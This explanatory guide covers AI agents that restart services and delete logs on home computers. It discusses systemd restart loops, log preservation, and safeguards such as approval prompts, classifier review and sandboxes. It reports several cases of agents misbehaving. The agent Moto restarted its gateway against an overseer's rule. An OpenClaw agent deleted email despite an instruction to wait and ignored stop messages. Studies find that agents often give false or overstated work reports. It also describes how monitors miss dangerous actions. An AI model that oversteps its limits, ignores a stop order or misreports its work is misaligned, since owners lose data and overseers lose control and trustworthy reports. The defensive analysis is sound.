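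A restart can also end the agent's own session. OpenClaw runs as a service called the gateway, which connects the model to its tools and to the owner's messaging apps. The unit file in the source code of OpenClaw (2026) configures systemd to stop the gateway and everything it has started, including the shell in which the agent runs its commands. If the agent runs a stop command followed by a start command, the stop kills the shell before the start can run. The gateway then stays down until someone starts it, because systemd does not automatically restart a service that was explicitly stopped. OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service* tells users not to chain a stop and a start in place of a restart. A single `systemctl restart` works even though the shell is killed, because systemd performs both the stop and the start.

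A restart can also leave writes unfinished. systemd normally stops a service by sending it SIGTERM, a signal to exit, and giving it time to finish. If the service is still running after the time limit, systemd kills it. The default limit is 90 seconds, according to Arch Linux's *systemd-system.conf(5)*, and OpenClaw's unit file sets it to 30. A gateway halfway through copying 40 gigabytes of video is unlikely to finish within either limit.

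Killing a program without first asking it to exit is worse. OSV's *CVE-2026-35667*, an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes a stop command in OpenClaw that did this, and lists data corruption among the results. The entry is about attackers, but the command would have killed processes the same way when an owner used it. OpenClaw fixed the fault in version 2026.3.24.

### The OpenClaw outage of March 2026

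Several of these risks came together on a computer where an OpenClaw agent called Moto managed its own gateway. The only account is moto-westai, a post by the agent itself, which also promotes a product from its maker, West AI Labs. It gives this timeline:

1. **02:01.** Moto restarted the gateway during a scheduled job, with nobody watching. Its rules reserved that decision for Jason, who oversaw it.
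2. **02:37.** A nightly update downloaded 1,266 changes to OpenClaw's code and rebuilt the program. The update script then tried to restart the gateway but lacked the administrator rights to do so. The new code was on the disk, and the old code was still running.
3. **02:37 to 10:07.** The connection to the chat service Discord failed about every 35 minutes, because a setting prevented the gateway from reconnecting. The process itself kept running. At 10:07 the connection to Telegram, another chat service, began to fail too.
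4. **10:18.** The accumulated errors triggered a restart, which loaded the new code. One of the 1,266 changes had made OpenClaw stricter about duplicate gateways, so the new process treated the old one as a leftover and killed it.
5. **10:18 to 10:49.** systemd was set to restart the gateway whenever it exited, after a ten-second delay. Each replacement found another gateway running and killed it, and systemd started the next one. This happened every 28 seconds or so, about 60 times in 31 minutes.
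6. **10:49.** Jason noticed that the agent was gone, and an investigation with Claude Code began. The gateway was stable again at 11:20.

Every restart also re-registered the agent's commands with Discord and Telegram. Telegram kept limiting the agent's requests for about 20 minutes after the loop ended.

OpenClaw's duplicate check made sure that no more than one gateway was running, and systemd made sure that at least one was. Either supervisor would have been reasonable on its own, but each one's repair triggered the other's.

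Moto broke a sensible rule with the 02:01 restart, but following it would probably not have prevented the outage. The nightly update would still have replaced the code and failed to restart the gateway, and the process left running would have been just as out of date. The post's description of the 02:01 restart as "the first domino" is therefore doubtful.

The first lasting repair was a new rule that let the agent run `systemctl` with administrator rights and without a password, so that the nightly update could restart the gateway. There is a case for this change, because the failed restart had left old code running for almost eight hours. A proper restart at 02:37 would have stopped the old process before starting the new one, so there might have been no duplicate to kill.

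But if the rule covers every use of `systemctl`, as the post seems to describe, the agent can now stop or disable any service on the computer. It could also set up a new service that runs any command as the administrator. If the two supervisors had begun to conflict at 02:37, the loop would have run until Jason noticed at 10:49, causing about 1,050 restarts instead of 60. A start limit could have ended the loop, but it was still on the list of pending repairs.

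A rule that permits only `systemctl restart openclaw.service` would have fixed the update script with far less risk. Running the gateway as a user service, as OpenClaw does by default, would have done the same, because a user service needs no administrator rights.

### How two gateways come to run at once

Moto's post doesn't explain how two gateways were running under one systemd service, which should have only one. *The Gateway That Wasn't There* (MoneyMachine, 2026) describes a similar case on a rented server. After an OpenClaw update in May 2026, the user restarted the gateway through systemd. Another OpenClaw process was already using the gateway's port, the numbered address at which a program accepts connections. Each new gateway crashed because the port was taken, and systemd kept restarting it until the service reached its start limit.

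During the loop, `systemctl status` showed the service as "active (running)". To repair it, the user killed the leftover process, cleared the limit with `systemctl reset-failed` and started the service again. The gateway was ready in 12 seconds.

The leftover gateway process's actual parent belonged to a user's session, so the process may have been a second copy of the gateway, started by that user's own service manager. MoneyMachine concludes instead that the gateway had split into a parent and a child process, and that the child kept running outside systemd's control after the parent exited. But Linux normally assigns process numbers in ascending order, and the leftover process had the number 2785130 while its supposed parent had 2785235, so the leftover probably started first.

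OpenClaw's documentation treats duplicate services as a known fault. *Gateway service and process* recommends one gateway per computer for most people and describes a loop on macOS in which two active OpenClaw background services make the gateway restart every few seconds. On Linux, OpenClaw's repair tool won't install a user-level service if a system-level one already exists. A changelog entry in OpenClaw's *CLI* records a fix for a related fault, in which a health check after a restart could wrongly identify the gateway's own child process as stale and kill it.

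According to OpenClaw's documentation, a new gateway that finds a healthy one already running under systemd now leaves that one in control and exits with code 78. The unit file sets systemd to restart the service after any exit except one with that code. This stops the kind of loop that Moto's gateway got into, but only if the existing gateway is healthy. If the process on the port isn't answering health checks, as in MoneyMachine's case, OpenClaw retries a limited number of times and then fails with an error.

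### Which loops a start limit stops

By default, systemd waits 100 milliseconds before each automatic restart and allows at most five starts of a service within ten seconds. In Stapelberg's timeline for a service that crashes 100 milliseconds after every start, the fifth start comes after 0.8 seconds, and systemd stops restarting the service after one second.

Slower loops can escape. If a service starts once every T seconds, the sixth start comes 5T seconds after the first. A limit of five starts in W seconds therefore stops the loop only if

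5T < W, or T < W/5

In the March outage T was about 28 seconds, so the sixth start came after about 140 seconds.

| Limit | Gap between starts that trips it | Effect on the 28-second loop |
|---|---|---|
| systemd's default, 5 starts in 10 seconds | Under 2 seconds | None |
| OpenClaw's unit file of April 2026, 5 in 60 seconds | Under 12 seconds | None |
| The repair pending after the outage, 5 in 300 seconds | Under 60 seconds | Ends it after 140 seconds |

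The default limit couldn't have stopped any loop on Moto's computer, because five restarts with a ten-second delay before each take at least 50 seconds. An earlier version of OpenClaw's unit file had the same weakness, because it set a five-second delay but no limit of its own. A longer delay disables the limit unless somebody also lengthens the limit's window.

Stapelberg objects to start limits on servers because they turn a short fault into a long one. Without a limit, services keep restarting and all come back on their own after a temporary fault. Suppose a program crashes at once whenever the internet connection is down, and systemd restarts it after ten seconds with a limit of five starts in 300 seconds. A one-minute interruption uses up the five starts, and the program stays down until somebody starts it by hand, which could take days on an unattended computer.

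Lengthening the delay before each restart is a compromise. In an example from the Arch Linux manual, systemd waits 10 seconds before the first restart, then 20, 40and 80, then 160 every time after that. In the March loop, each gateway seems to have lasted about 18 seconds before another killed it. With these delays, systemd would have restarted the gateway 13 times in 31 minutes instead of about 60, and the gateway would still have recovered from a temporary fault within about three minutes.

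The growing delays would also have kept the proposed limit from tripping, because the sixth start would have come after 400 seconds, outside the 300-second window. A limit of ten starts in an hour would work better with these delays and would have ended the loop after 21.5 minutes.

The systemd manual recommends `Restart=on-failure` for long-running services. With that setting, systemd doesn't restart a service that exits in response to SIGTERM. Moto's post doesn't specify which signal OpenClaw's duplicate check used, but if it was SIGTERM, this setting might have ended the loop at the first kill.

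Manual starts also count towards the limit. An agent that keeps retrying a broken service can therefore reach the limit and get a new error unrelated to the original fault. If the agent then runs `reset-failed` before every attempt, the limit no longer works and the agent creates its own restart loop.

launchd has a protection that OpenClaw describes as undocumented. After a burst of crashes, it can stop restarting a service that is set to stay alive, until someone logs in or opens the gateway's dashboard. The owner finds that the agent has been silent for an hour, and it comes back as soon as they look at it. OpenClaw suggests a script that checks every five minutes and starts the gateway if it isn't running. That adds a second supervisor, though one that acts only when the gateway is down.

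### Making a restart safer

Before restarting anything, an agent should find out what the restart will reach. On Linux, one command covers the three kinds of dependency that spread a restart:

```
systemctl show -p RequiredBy,BoundBy,ConsistsOf database.service
```

These are the inverses of `Requires=`, `BindsTo=` and `PartOf=`. The agent has to repeat the command for every service it finds, because restarting that service can restart others. The list leaves out programs that use the database without declaring a dependency on it.

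Large data centres automate this check. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network equipment for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Before each action, the system works out which services and customers a failure would affect, and confirms that other equipment can take over. If the effect would be too wide, it refers the action to a person. It also limits how often agents act and reduces their authority if too many repairs fail.

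Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults on their own, and that fewer than 5% of their repairs were unnecessary, with no effect on customers. The paper does not give the incident counts behind these figures. A household computer usually has only one database and no standby to take over from it, so the only safeguards that carry over easily are the list of affected services, the limit on attempts and the checks afterwards.

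The next step is to validate the configuration. Many services have a command for this, such as `nginx -t` for the web server nginx. In OpenClaw, `openclaw gateway start` validates the configuration first, but `openclaw gateway restart` proceeds with an invalid one and only prints a warning. That helps an owner trying to revive a broken gateway. An unattended agent whose gateway still works should treat the warning as a reason not to restart.

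The service also needs time to finish its work. With `openclaw gateway restart --safe`, the running gateway checks for active work and restarts once that work is done, according to OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision*. It combines multiple restart requests into one. It waits for up to five minutes and then forces the restart, so an hour-long copy can still be cut off. Without `--safe`, the user can set a different limit or wait indefinitely, but with an indefinite wait, a hung task can block the restart forever.

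When an agent restarts the service it runs in, a process outside that service has to finish the job. OpenClaw handles this differently on each system:

- On macOS, it passes the restart to a separate helper process, which survives when launchd kills the gateway. It refuses a stop that comes from inside the gateway and asks the user to run the command from another terminal.
- On Windows, a restart command from the agent's shell automatically takes the safe route, and the gateway arranges its own relaunch through the Task Scheduler.
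- On Linux, the agent has to request the safe route with `--safe`. If the owner asks for a stop through OpenClaw's chat, the stop command runs outside the gateway's group of processes, so that systemd doesn't kill it along with them.

On any of these systems, an agent can bypass the design by calling the service manager directly. `systemctl restart` doesn't wait for active work the way `--safe` does.

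### Checking that the service has recovered

A restart command may report success when the restart has only been scheduled. OpenClaw's documentation warns that some of its commands confirm the request but not that the new gateway is healthy, so the agent has to check afterwards.

A liveness check shows that a process is running, and a readiness check shows that it can do its job. OpenClaw provides these at `/healthz` and `/readyz` respectively, and its readiness check includes the connections to chat services. Moto's gateway ran for hours with a failing Discord connection. A liveness check would probably have passed throughout, while a readiness check could have flagged the failure before the loop began.

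A single check can miss a restart loop, because the service works for a few seconds at a time. Copes notes in *Reliability and resources* that the uptime in `systemctl status` returns to zero with each restart, which reveals the loop. OpenClaw suggests listing the gateway's process number four times at ten-second intervals to confirm that it doesn't change. Those checks span 30 seconds, which is just long enough to catch a 28-second loop but too short to catch one slowed by growing delays. On Linux, `systemctl show -p NRestarts` gives the number of automatic restarts, so an agent can compare the count over ten minutes. The agent should also check every service on its list of dependents.

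Only one supervisor should be able to restart the service. Owners who use their own process manager can set OpenClaw to hand control to it. OpenClaw then won't install, start or stop its own service, or update itself. Its commands also no longer kill a process just because it holds the gateway's port. They leave a gateway running if they can verify that it is alive, even when it is slow to start, and report an unidentified process instead of killing it.

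### Rehearsing a restart

An agent can preview some file operations with a dry run, but `systemctl` has no such option for restarting a service. The agent can test only parts of the restart, by validating the configuration or by starting a second copy of the program with its own settings and a free port, which OpenClaw supports through isolated profiles. If the copy fails to start, the live service is still running.

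An updated program may also convert its database to a new format when it first starts. If the old version can't read that format, restarting it doesn't undo the damage. OpenClaw advises owners who use their own process manager to copy the database before an update and have the new version check the copy. It warns that comparing version numbers isn't enough, because two databases with the same number can differ in structure.

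A second copy can't reproduce everything about the live service, because it has no unfinished work or dependents and uses a different port. If it connects to the same chat accounts, it may disturb the running gateway. An isolated copy of Moto's new gateway would probably have started without trouble, because the loop began only when the new code ran alongside an older gateway under systemd. To rehearse that, Jason would have needed a virtual copy of the whole computer, with the old gateway running and the same restart settings. The real restart is therefore safest when someone is there to watch it.

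## Lost logs and the search for the cause

The OpenClaw outage has a minute-by-minute timeline because records of that night survived. After many accidents, the records are missing because the run that did the damage also deleted them or replaced them with newer entries. The owner then can't tell whether the agent, another program or a failing disk was at fault, and the same thing may happen again.

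In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes losing a code repository and everything else in the folder that contained it, without having asked for a deletion. The user downloaded the repository again, soon lost it a second time, and still couldn't tell whether the agent or a background process in macOS was responsible.

### What an investigator needs

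Security investigators usually start from a user account, follow it to the programs it ran and the files they touched, and build a timeline, according to *When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026). On a personal computer the account is little help, because the agent works under the owner's own. The investigator has to rely on other evidence, much of it in the transcript, the harness's record of the session:

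| Evidence | What it shows | Where it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Which change came before the fault | Times in the service logs and the transcript |
| Exact commands | What the agent ran, in which folder and with which variable values | The transcript, often without the variable values |
| State before the run | What is missing or different now | Backups, snapshots and old file listings |
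| Exit codes (the number a program returns when it ends, 0 for success) | Whether each command worked, and how a service died | The transcript, the service manager and its log |

The variable values matter because `rm -rf "$HOME"` looks the same in a transcript whichever folder `HOME` refers to.

Even detailed records can lead people to blame the wrong program. In March 2026 a Claude Code user reported that edits not yet saved to Git were disappearing every ten minutes. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) lists the evidence: more than 95 entries in Git's own log at exact ten-minute intervals, lock files that appeared at the moment of each reset, and no separate Git program running. The user later found that the real cause was a tool of their own, left running for testing, which reset the folder every time it checked for updates.

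Those records showed what happened and when, but not which process did it. Linux's audit system can record which process made each change to a file, if someone has already set a rule for that folder.

### Clean-ups that treat logs as junk

Logs are large, old and rarely opened, so they look like junk by most of the signs an agent can check. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* points out that the people who delete logs in companies often have different goals from the people who need them after an incident. An agent told to free ten gigabytes is in a similar position to the people who delete them, because every deleted log counts towards its target and the loss matters only if something goes wrong later.

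Published cases of agents deleting logs or diagnostics during ordinary maintenance are few. People seldom miss a log until they need it, and by then the record of its deletion may be gone too, so the small number is weak evidence that it rarely happens. Two cases come close:

- In *Files suddenly erased using 0.50.0 on Ubuntu*, a Cursor user lost all of a project's files, and the chat with the agent disappeared as well. Screenshots showed that a shell script had run, but the user found no log file, and the cause remained open.
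- In January 2026 contributors to OpenCode, an open-source harness, were fixing its routine for trimming old logs, which could delete the current one. The routine also didn't sort the files first, so it could delete recent logs and keep older ones. The fault was in the harness and involved no decision by a model.

Developers have begun to guard against the loss of logs. The open-source agent project gptme requires clean-up scripts to keep session transcripts indefinitely. Its *Trajectory Persistence* lists a model's suggestion to "clean up old session data" as one sign that the rule applies. In July 2026 Anthropic added a rule to Claude Code's auto mode that blocks tampering with transcripts, according to Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes*.

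A folder called "logs" may also contain other files. OpenClaw saves its crash reports in `~/.openclaw/logs/stability/`, where a clean-up of old logs could delete them. On a Mac, OpenClaw's gateway logs a line when it shuts down normally but not when it crashes, so a missing line can be evidence of a crash. If an agent has trimmed that line from the log, a normal shutdown may look like a crash.

### Deleted logs that are still open

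When an agent deletes a log on Linux while a service is writing to it, the file's name disappears from the folder, but the service keeps writing to the file. The contents stay on the disk until the last program using the file closes it, according to the Linux man-pages.

This can lead an agent to destroy the last copy of a log. Suppose it deletes a 20-gigabyte log to free space, then finds that disk usage hasn't changed. The usual remedy is to restart the service, but that closes the file, which frees the space and erases the log.

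Until then, an administrator can still copy the contents. If the service has the process number 4821, these commands find the log and save it to a USB drive:

```
ls -l /proc/4821/fd
cp /proc/4821/fd/3 /media/usb/service.log
```

The first command lists the files the process has open and marks the deleted ones. The second copies file number 3, assuming this is the log.

Emptying the log with `> service.log` frees the space without a restart, but the old contents are lost immediately.

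### How a restart loop pushes out old records

On a typical Linux computer with systemd, services send their messages to the journal, a shared log that the program journald maintains. By default, the journal can use 10% of the file system, up to 4 gigabytes, according to the Linux manual page *journald.conf(5)*. When the journal reaches its limit, journald deletes old journal files to make room. A service in a restart loop writes the same errors at every start, and these gradually replace everything else.

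Let S be the journal's size limit in gigabytes and r the rate at which the loop fills it, in gigabytes an hour. The messages from just before the fault are the newest when the loop begins, so they last until the loop has written about S gigabytes. That takes

t = S / r hours

| Size limit | Loop writes 0.1 GB an hour | Loop writes 1 GB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB (default on disks of 40 GB or more) | 40 hours | 4 hours |
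| 1.6 GB (default on a 16 GB memory card) | 16 hours | 96 minutes |
| 256 MB | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes |

With the default limit on a large disk and the slower loop, the first log entries from a fault that began at 18:00 on Friday would be gone by about 10:00 on Sunday. The times are approximate because journald deletes whole files and other services also write to the journal.

The 256-megabyte limit comes from Linux Audit's *How to limit the disk usage of the systemd journal*, which warns that this limit may be too small for some systems. An agent that adopts the limit to save space keeps one sixteenth of the log history that the 4-gigabyte default allows.

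journald also limits how fast a service can write. The basic limit is 10,000 messages in 30 seconds, and journald multiplies it by a factor that depends on free space, which is 4 when between 256 megabytes and 4 gigabytes are available. At 40,000 messages of 500 bytes each, a service could still write 2.4 gigabytes an hour and replace a 4-gigabyte journal in 100 minutes. Because the limit applies to each service separately, one service's flood doesn't block new messages from the others. But they all share the same space, so it does push out their old ones.

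Cutting the power to stop a runaway agent can lose the most recent log messages. journald may wait up to five minutes before syncing ordinary messages to disk, but it syncs the most severe ones immediately.

### Exit codes and crash dumps

systemd holds the exit code of a service in memory. When nothing needs the service's unit any longer, systemd unloads it and loses the exit code, any signal that killed the service and its resource statistics, except for what is in the log, as *systemd.unit(5)* explains. Failed units stay loaded by default, but an agent that runs `reset-failed` to clear a start limit also clears the failed state that keeps them there. Starting the service again replaces the old result with that of the new run. If a loop has meanwhile pushed the old messages out of the journal, no copy of the exit code is left.

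Exit information can help narrow down the cause. For OpenClaw's gateway on Linux, the status `6/ABRT` together with a particular memory error means the program aborted after detecting memory corruption. Running out of memory is a different fault and would need a different repair. The status doesn't identify the code that caused the corruption.

To find that code, a programmer needs a core dump, a copy of the program's memory at the moment of the crash. OpenClaw advises owners to set up core dumps before the next failure. A new size limit for dumps takes effect only when the service restarts. A gateway that uses several gigabytes of memory needs as much space for its dump. Even a status that includes the word "dumped" doesn't prove that the computer saved the dump.

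Apport, Ubuntu's crash reporter, might not save a new report if one already exists for the same program and user. OpenClaw recommends moving the old report to a private folder, which lets Apport save a new one and preserves the old evidence.

### Why the agent's account is not enough

Many owners ask the agent what happened, but a model can write an explanation without any record of what happened. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 68% of agents were unaware of the harm and 11% gave a false account. After a long session, the agent may also be answering from a condensed version of the conversation. In *Source file deletion*, a Cursor user asked why three source files had vanished. The agent suggested that a delayed operation had applied an old version of the files, or that a Git command had gone wrong around symbolic links. The user replied that no symbolic links were involved.

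Unreliable reports are common even when nobody has noticed an accident. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from programming sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, of which 69% overstated what the agent had achieved and 7% presented an unproven cause as established. One agent reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" when the old process was still running and the new version hadn't started.

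Reports also leave out most of the run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions from the same public collection that Yang and colleagues used. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. The comparison covers only the types of action and their order, so it doesn't show that the reports were false. But when an agent departs from its plan, someone who reads only the report may reconstruct the planned actions instead of the actual ones.

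An agent can also test its repair and still be wrong. In a trial for *Incident-Arena* (2026), a separate program brought back a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved, each time after a test succeeded in the gap before the fault returned. Without the program, all 17 runs ended in a repair and a correct report.

The transcript is better evidence than the agent's report, because the harness records each command and its output during the run. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an investigation in which the transcript contained the exact command, along with notes showing that the agent had mistaken the operation for a read-only one. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares reports with transcripts, so it can't work if the transcript is lost. It found 87% of the unfaithful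 claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

An agent that wipes the home directory also deletes any transcripts stored there. A chat missing from the history list may still exist on disk, however. According to *Chat history gets deleted when project is deleted*, Cursor stops listing a deleted project's chats but keeps their transcript files in a separate folder.

An owner might instead have a second agent read the logs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The owner therefore has reason to ask the second agent for the log lines that support its conclusion, and to look them up.

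### Records the agent can't delete

Most agents keep a simple log file that their own tools can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The paper recommends append-only storage, which accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones. On Linux, an administrator can make a file append-only with `chattr +a`. An agent then can't delete or rewrite the file unless it has administrator rights, which would let it remove the setting.

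A program can still add false records to append-only storage. The harness and the agent's shell commands normally run under the same account, so a separate program should write the log. The journal already works this way. Journald writes the files, and ordinary users can only read their own. If the harness sent every command and exit code to the journal, the agent couldn't delete them without administrator rights. The owner can also put a noisy service in a separate journal with its own size limit, so that a restart loop pushes out only that service's messages.

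journald can seal its files cryptographically, which makes later changes detectable once somebody has created a key. Sealing doesn't prevent deletion.

A copy of the logs on another machine survives if the agent wipes the disk. journald can forward messages over a network as they arrive, but it waits for each transfer. The Linux manual warns that this can be very slow, and that forwarding to a console that has hung can block journald and then the services trying to log. Copying new messages once a minute avoids the wait and risks losing only about a minute of records. A synchronised folder is a poor place for the copy, because deleting the original logs would delete the copy too. The other machine should accept new records but refuse instructions to delete old ones.

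Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. In November 2025, a missing setting caused one of OpenAI's services to drop its audit records. The company had no alert for a fall in the number of records and learned of the fault from a customer in February, according to its incident report (OpenAI, 2026). At home, the second machine could message the owner when a day passes without new records.

journald's time setting only limits how long messages are kept, so the owner has to use the size limit to set a minimum. To keep messages for a given number of hours during a loop, the size limit has to be at least that number times the hourly log volume. Three days at 0.1 gigabytes an hour takes 7.2 gigabytes, so the owner would have to raise the 4-gigabyte default. Claude Code keeps its transcripts for 30 days by default, according to Aident AI's *Claude Code Session History Missing?*. That may be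 too short to trace a silent overwrite in a folder that the owner opens once a year.

Ordinary logs also don't list the files a command changed unless the command prints them. A file system can record these changes itself. For example, YoloFS, by Zhong and colleagues, keeps a journal of every deletion and rename, whichever program caused it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, and let users inspect the logs. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works and found more research on how long-running agents accumulate and retrieve stored information than on how to govern or recover it.

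### Saving the evidence before a repair

A restart may bring a service back and remove the evidence of why it failed. Before restarting anything, the owner or a script should:

1. Stop the agent from running further commands.
2. Save the service's status and the journal to another disk.
3. Copy any deleted logs that the service still has open.
4. Copy the harness's transcripts.

For a photo library, the second step might be:

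```
systemctl show photos.service > /media/usb/status.txt
journalctl --since "2 days ago" > /media/usb/journal.txt
```

The copies go to another disk so that they don't overwrite deleted files. An unattended agent could use a restart script that always saves this information first. This usually delays the restart by only a few seconds, but a core dump can take longer.

OpenClaw can also export a diagnostic bundle with sensitive details removed. It doesn't write one automatically when the gateway runs short of memory, so somebody has to request the export afterwards.

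### Disk space and private data

Records of commands and lists of files take little space. If each command is logged with its time, folder and exit code in 500 bytes, 1,000 commands a day add up to about 180 megabytes a year. At 200 bytes a line, a list of the 55,550 deletions in the options-data project would have taken up about 11 megabytes. Core dumps and copies of file contents need far more space.

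Claude Code's transcripts are unencrypted and will contain any password a command prints, according to Anthropic's *claude directory*. Anthropic suggests a shorter retention period to reduce this privacy risk, but that also gives the owner less time to investigate.

The same contents can be valuable after an accident. In *Show HN*, the programmer rikk3rt describes how Claude Code deleted research notes through a symbolic link when the last backup was a month old. The programmer recovered the notes by writing a tool that searches Claude Code's session history and extracts every file it has read, edited or written. A thief with access to the session history could extract the same files.

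Privacy concerns can also keep others from helping. In *Critical incident*, a Cursor user who had lost a Documents folder saved the logs but wouldn't post them publicly in case they contained sensitive information, so people on the forum couldn't check the cause.

A log that stores paths, sizes and hashes instead of contents avoids much of this exposure. The owner can use it to identify which files a command destroyed, but not to restore them. Paths can still reveal private information, as a file named `divorce-lawyer.pdf` might, so the owner should encrypt any logs that go to another machine.

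## Instructions, approval prompts, command filters and sandboxes

Logs help after an accident, while four other controls can act before or during a command. From weakest to strongest, these are written instructions, approval prompts, command filters and sandboxes. An instruction works only if the model follows it. An approval prompt depends on a person judging the command, and a filter compares the command's text with patterns. A sandbox uses the operating system to block access to anything outside set limits, whatever the command looks like.

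All four fail in practice. Of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, 218 involved a failure in the harness and 105 a failure in the user's review:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Harness: guardrail failures** | 147 |
| Rules for the built-in tools didn't cover the shell | 77 |
| A filter misjudged a command's effect | 52 |
| The sandbox was too strict or too loose | 41 |
| **Harness: rigid policy**, a fixed rule that didn't suit the task | 130 |
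| **User: automatic approval** | 80 |
| **User: uninformative approval**, a prompt that didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

The numbers overlap, and the sample leaves out every accident that a control prevented.

### Written instructions

An owner can type an instruction into the conversation or keep it in a file that the harness gives the model in every session. Anthropic explains that both kinds of instruction influence what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

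In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted personal email belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, despite an instruction to wait for approval. The agent, running on a Mac Mini, had been archiving old mail from several accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue then asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

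Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the approach had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the condensing of a long conversation, and the instruction was lost. This explanation is plausible, though it rests on Yue's account alone. It also implies that a trial on a small inbox or folder can't reveal the problem, because the conversation never gets long enough to be condensed.

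At 18:00 Yue asked from a phone what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next three minutes. The agent kept going, and Yue had to run to the Mac Mini to end the processes there. Compaction doesn't explain this, because the messages were new and can't have been lost with the older text. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its current round of work. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but Yue's messages all contained other words.

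The agent later added the rule to `MEMORY.md`, a file whose contents survive compaction. That would help when compaction removes an instruction from the model's context, but not when the model fails to follow an instruction that is still there. Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented both kinds of failure.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, offers some extra protection. If a user writes "don't push", it blocks matching actions. But it finds such limits by rereading the conversation at every check, so compaction can remove them too. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. The harness stores and enforces that rule separately from the conversation.

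### Approval prompts

An approval prompt shows the user an action, and the harness waits for an answer. The user can stop any action shown, but has to recognise the danger from the text. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In another of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. The prompt showed a dense chain of commands and included an option to turn off future prompts for `sed -i`, which can change the contents of any file the user can edit.

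*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a shell that runs each command in a sandbox and gives the user a short summary of the files the command added, deleted or changed.

Better-worded approval prompts won't help if people have stopped reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

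Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own files, which may have made them less careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts. But neither point readily explains why testers who had already answered many prompts refused less often.

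Users give plans more thought than single actions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of the prompts for single actions. Users reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but a plan at least describes the intended result and usually comes once instead of dozens of times.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside its sandbox. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

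### A second model as the approver

Auto mode replaces the person with a model called the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-step check. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again and reasons before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. But without the tool results, the classifier can't check many of the agent's assumptions about the disk. If an agent wrongly assumes a folder is empty and deletes it, the classifier doesn't have the listing that would show the files.

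Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| Check | Ordinary actions blocked | Unwanted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick step only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step removes most of the false alarms but lets more unwanted actions through. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a run of 100 actions has about a one in three chance of at least one needless block. The 17% is less certain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

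In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Requests to clean up a home computer are often just as vague.

The classifier still did far better than the testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have blocked 943, just under 90%.

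Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

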